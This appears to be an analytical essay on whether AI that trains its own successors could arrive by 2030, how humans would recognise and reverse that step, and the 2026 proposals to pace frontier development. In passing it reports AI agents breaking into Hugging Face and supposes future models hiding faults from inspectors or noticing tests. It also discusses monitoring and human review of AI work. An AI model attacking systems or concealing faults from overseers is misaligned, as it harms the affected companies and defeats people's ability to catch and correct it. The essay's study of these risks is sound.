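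Clark's two figures imply that 2028 is the critical year. He thought it 70% likely that the event would not happen by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, his figures give it about a 43% chance (30/70) of happening in 2028. He also wrote that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. This seems too strong, because he gave that outcome a probability of up to 40%, and the event could still happen in 2029.

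His forecast is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that in September 2025 Clark confirmed that the company still roughly stood by its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Such an AI would beat Nobel laureates in most fields, so it should be able to do AI research. Eight months later, Clark gave only a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. Either he had become more cautious or his own view had always differed from the company's.

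Training a successor may also require no new ideas. An AI could produce a better model by following an existing recipe with more chips and somewhat better data. Clark expects that AI could advance itself this way, though more slowly than if it were creative. The event he describes could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion.

Kaplan's claim depends on four assumptions, each open to doubt: that such AI will exist by 2030, that people will recognise the moment of choice, that humanity will make the choice, and that it will be hard to reverse.

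### Whether such AI will exist by 2030

Clark based his forecast on public test results. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Mythos Preview. On MLE-Bench, which uses 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent trains a small model to do better on a set of exams, is closer to the event he was forecasting. The best agents reached 25 to 28%, while versions of the same models trained by experts at leading companies scored 51%.

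The best objection is that these tests mostly measure engineering, and AI may never learn to choose good research problems just from more data and chips. Clark takes this seriously and pointed to Move 37, which astonished professional players when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in a 2016 game of Go. He wrote that AI had not produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since, and he counted this as weak evidence against his own forecast.

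The mathematical results of 2026 have largely answered that point. In May, Clark cited a proof that researchers had found with substantial help from Google's Gemini, and a project in which a Gemini model worked through about 700 of Erdős's problems and produced 13 solutions, one of them interesting. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians chose that problem long ago, and a computer could check the proof. AI still does poorly when it has to invent a training method or decide what a result means.

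AI therefore looks quite likely to be able to train its successor by 2030, though this is far from certain. The early end of Amodei's range, January 2027, looks too early, because it is only weeks away and in August 2026 Claude did none of Anthropic's research and development fully autonomously.

### Whether anyone would recognise the moment

AI could take over the work of training its successors so gradually that there is never an occasion, such as a meeting, when someone says yes or no. Kaplan's word "decision" suggests that there will be one.

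Suppose people do all of a company's AI research at first, and their share then falls by a twentieth every month. The last column shows how much work the company gets done for each hour a person works.

| Time | People's share of the work | Hours of work done per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 1 |
| 1 year | 54% | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 29% | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 16% | 6.3 |
| 5 years | 4.6% | 22 |

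No month looks very different from the one before. A rule that people must do at least 10% of the work would first be broken in month 45, when their share fell from 10.5% to 9.9%. The staff would probably not notice, and anyone who proposed stopping that month would have to explain why 9.9% was dangerous when 10.5% had been fine. The share never reaches zero, so the company could always truthfully say that people were involved.

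Anthropic, METR and Cotra couldn't agree on whether AI had crossed the threshold of doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, even though METR had spent eleven weeks at the company. A threshold for AI that trains its successor would be no easier to measure.

The gradual case is a good objection to the idea that a moment of choice will arrive on its own, but it doesn't show that companies can't create one. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of money, and people currently have to approve both. A company could require a named person's permission before an AI starts such a run, changes the rules for scoring a new model or raises its own spending limit. Giving up any of these controls would be a recognisable decision, however gradually AI had taken over the rest of the work.

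Approval can become a formality, though. If the AI's last thousand proposals were good, a busy manager will not study the next one closely. Airport staff who watch luggage scans all day almost never see a weapon, so airports insert fake images of weapons to check that the staff are still paying attention. An AI company could likewise mix flawed training plans in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught very few, people would no longer be making the decision, even if the procedure still required their approval.

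Axios reports that The Anthropic Institute has asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise to test how a company's leaders, its board and governments would make decisions. The drill would be most useful if it started with slow, month-by-month change, because leaders are less likely to respond to that than to a sudden alarm.

### Who would choose

Kaplan described the decision as humanity's, and urged governments and society to get involved. As things stand, a few companies would decide, because they own the chips, employ the researchers and know how much of the work AI is doing. OpenAI has already made automating AI research an objective. Clark cites its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month that it had met the goal, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It presented both as research targets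 and did not ask the public whether to pursue them.

Governments can still overrule a company, at least in the United States. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz's *AI #173* recounts. The administration cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's staff flew to Washington and met officials the following Monday. The controls were temporary, but they showed that a government can stop a frontier model almost overnight.

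Those models were easier to act against than AI research would be, because the public was using them. A company can use a model to develop its successor without releasing either one, so officials may not know there is anything to stop. One government's veto also doesn't apply in other countries. For humanity to decide in any real sense, governments would need to know what was happening inside the companies, and the governments of the leading AI countries would have to agree on what to do, neither of which is the case yet.

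### Whether the step could be reversed

A company that regretted letting AI run its research could turn the system off, return to an older model and put people back in charge. This is the best reason to doubt that the choice is final. Letting an AI train one successor in a sealed data centre, with people examining the result before anyone uses it, might be no harder to reverse than any other experiment.

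Going back would get more expensive over time, however. Suppose AI makes a company's progress g times as fast, and the company returns to its old pace for m months while a rival does not. It then falls behind by

(g − 1) · m

months of progress at the old pace. With g at 2, a six-month retreat costs six months of progress. With g at 10, it costs 54 months, or four and a half years. The more successful the automated research was, the harder it would be for a company to give it up.

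People might also lose the ability to take over the training. Clark warns that as AI contributes more to its own training, the methods could change so much that people no longer understand them well. Researchers who had spent three years approving an AI's work would be out of practice at doing it themselves.

Faults in the AI could be harder still to reverse, because an AI with a hidden fault might pass it on. Clark gives a simple calculation. If a method of keeping AI safe works 99.9% of the time in each generation, the chance that it has never failed is

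0.999ⁿ

after n generations, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. At the rate of six generations a year, 50 generations would take more than eight years, but self-improving AI might get through them much sooner.

The calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a fault. Suppose instead that each generation has a chance e of acquiring one, and that people have a chance c of finding and removing a fault that is already there. In the long run, the share of generations without a fault is

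c / (c + e)

With e at 0.1% and c at 10%, the share of sound generations is 99%, so even mediocre inspection would keep most of them sound. If c falls to 0.1%, the share drops to 50%. The danger therefore depends less on whether training is perfect than on whether people can still find faults in systems smarter than they are. Those systems may know when people are testing them, and a faulty one might hide its fault, so c could fall just as it became most important.

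Kaplan is right that letting AI train its successors could become hard to undo, but it would not be hard at first. The best time to reverse the decision would be early, when the danger was least obvious.

### Proposals for slowing down

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June 2026, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It promised to research how companies could verify that others had stopped. If verification systems existed, it expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

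The article concedes that one company could pause immediately, but says this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. Another developer would take the lead, and the world would still have no way to deliberate about what to do next. A useful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic raised these questions without answering them.

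Time could be valuable even if AI does most of the safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that automated researchers would still need enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe.

On 28 July Amodei and others in the industry made a similar request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, with international coordination. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Fortune (2026) linked the letter to alarm over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

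The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one developer from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Verification helps because it makes defection riskier. Suppose that a developer who secretly breaks a pause gains G if nobody finds out. If inspectors catch it, the pause collapses and it loses V, the pause's value to it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is higher than

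G / (G + V)

If a secret lead is worth four times as much as the pause, inspectors must catch more than 80% of cheats. If the two are worth the same, catching more than half is enough.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for the slowdown itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026), his reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

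Amodei's plan had three parts, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes it. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Second, they would work with democratic governments on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for a waiver because American companies might break competition law by agreeing to slow down together. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

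Amodei thought the most feasible of those agreements was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought testing every model before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer.

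Countries would be less tempted to cheat on a speed limit than on a full stop, because cheating would gain them only the difference between full speed and the limit, which makes G smaller. But inspectors could more easily tell whether a data centre was training anything than whether AI research inside it was going 20% too fast. There is also no agreed unit for the speed of AI research. Even with detailed internal data from Anthropic, METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

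Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first part of the plan. Access for evaluators is useful because later agreements would depend on it, but it doesn't slow anything down. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and that companies need not wait for a law or a waiver before improving safety. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post that Boak quotes.

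The plan also marked a change in Amodei's position. In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would continue regardless. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies first gained a lead by denying those countries chips. By September he was asking for more than that, after AI had improved faster than he expected over those eight months and a swarm of agents had attacked a real company.

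### How governments responded

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen". He mainly cited competition with China, saying "whoever wins with AI wins." According to Boak, on 14 September Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

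Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was less dismissive. He wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders, but said nobody needed to panic. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

Foreign governments gave Amodei little more encouragement. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, and that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy to contain China. Trump believed the opposite, that a slowdown would help China, but either belief is enough to prevent an agreement.

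The two countries have since moved a little closer. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said after a November meeting with Xi that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The incident channel is roughly what Clark had recommended in May, when he compared AI to the Cold War and pointed to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it falls far short of a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

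EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, from December, reports that Amodei would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but questioned whether it could last. He preferred measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

### The case that a pause is impossible

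Some doubts about a pause are technical. Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the chips they run on have many ordinary uses. It points to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement on a complex technology. Its inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. But arms control took decades to develop, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

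Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use as much electricity as a city and need chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could begin there. But better software keeps reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates it recently has, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 6,400 in three years. A pause on large training runs that allowed software research to continue would therefore get harder to enforce every year. Extending the pause to software research would mean restricting what people do on fairly ordinary computers.

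These problems make a long global pause very difficult. A short pause among a handful of companies would be easier, because their data centres are known and their staff would probably notice a secret project. Six months might give evaluators time to examine a new generation of models before those models started work on the next one, though such a pause would do little to stop a determined government.

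Opponents of the July letter often disagree with its supporters about how fast AI will develop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that the opponents want AI to go fast but imagine a kind of fast that is "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to develop like the internet sees a slowdown as a pure loss, while someone who expects it to outgrow human control within a few years would give up a lot for extra time. Mowshowitz grants that slowing AI gives some group of people power over its course, and that there are good reasons to worry about this.

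### What Anthropic has bound itself to do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

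Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. If rivals are close behind, it promises mainly to match or exceed their precautions. It separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't have to stop if it passes the threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. It has to explain the danger and its precautions in regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

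This gives Anthropic the most freedom in a close race, when every developer has the strongest reason to cut corners. But if Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and faster than its rivals, it could soon have the kind of lead that the policy describes. Even then, under the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether the lead and the risk are significant.

In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were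 one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

That verdict is fairly reassuring about July's models but worrying for Kaplan's decision. Limited abilities would no longer keep an AI safe if it could build its successor, so Anthropic would have to rely on the safeguards, training and monitoring that METR found less convincing.

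### The charge that the warnings serve the business

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, are among the critics who see the warnings as marketing or as a bid for favourable regulation. Warning that a product might escape human control can help advertise it, because it makes the product sound powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and that Anthropic's June article came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares.

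The suspicion about regulation is better founded. If every developer slows to half speed, a rival three months behind becomes six months behind, since it needs twice as long to cover the same distance. Companies near the front would keep their places, and newcomers would find it harder to catch up. Large companies can also afford lawyers and safety tests that small ones can't. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

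Anthropic has answered both charges. Clark told Axios that the company's motive had always been to "tell the whole story", benefits as well as risks. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic had supported a Californian law that exempts smaller companies, which suggests it was not trying to keep them out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for binding rules on frontier models, like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Such rules would let the government block Anthropic's own products.

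His January essay also says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic "to pay quite significant costs", a line Lockwood picked out in his reading notes. So far the company has offered few sacrifices of that size. Its promise to pause requires no sacrifice unless its rivals pause too. Giving evaluators access takes staff time and exposes the company to embarrassment, as METR's reviews show, but leaves it free to keep improving its models.

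Motive is a poor guide to whether the warnings are true. Clark based his forecast on published tests that anyone can examine. Employees of several rival companies signed the July letter, and they had no reason to advertise Claude, although most of them benefit when people think AI is powerful. The charge is more useful as a reason to check Anthropic's private figures and examine who gains from each rule the company proposes.

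Amodei accepts that the public distrusts the industry. He says people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

### The case that Anthropic should not build such systems

Some critics believe the warnings and think Anthropic should act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. That October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity, ABC News reports.

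In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Amodei presents himself as the sensible middle between two extremes and dismisses people who speak more plainly about the danger, while his own company races towards superintelligence.

Anthropic usually answers that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rules. The company's access to governments and its detailed reports partly support this argument. But the argument also depends on other companies being nearly as fast. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times for models from all developers. If that gap is real, Anthropic is now helping to set the pace and can't justify its speed by saying that others would get there just as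 soon.

Anthropic could reply that its lead makes its call for a slowdown credible, since a company in last place would have an obvious reason to ask the others to wait. That is a fair point about September's proposal, but the critics still wouldn't know what Anthropic will do if the proposal fails. The company has said that it expects to pause if others verifiably do, and that it may delay if it is far enough ahead. It has not said publicly how great the danger would have to be for it to stop when its rivals are close behind and won't stop.
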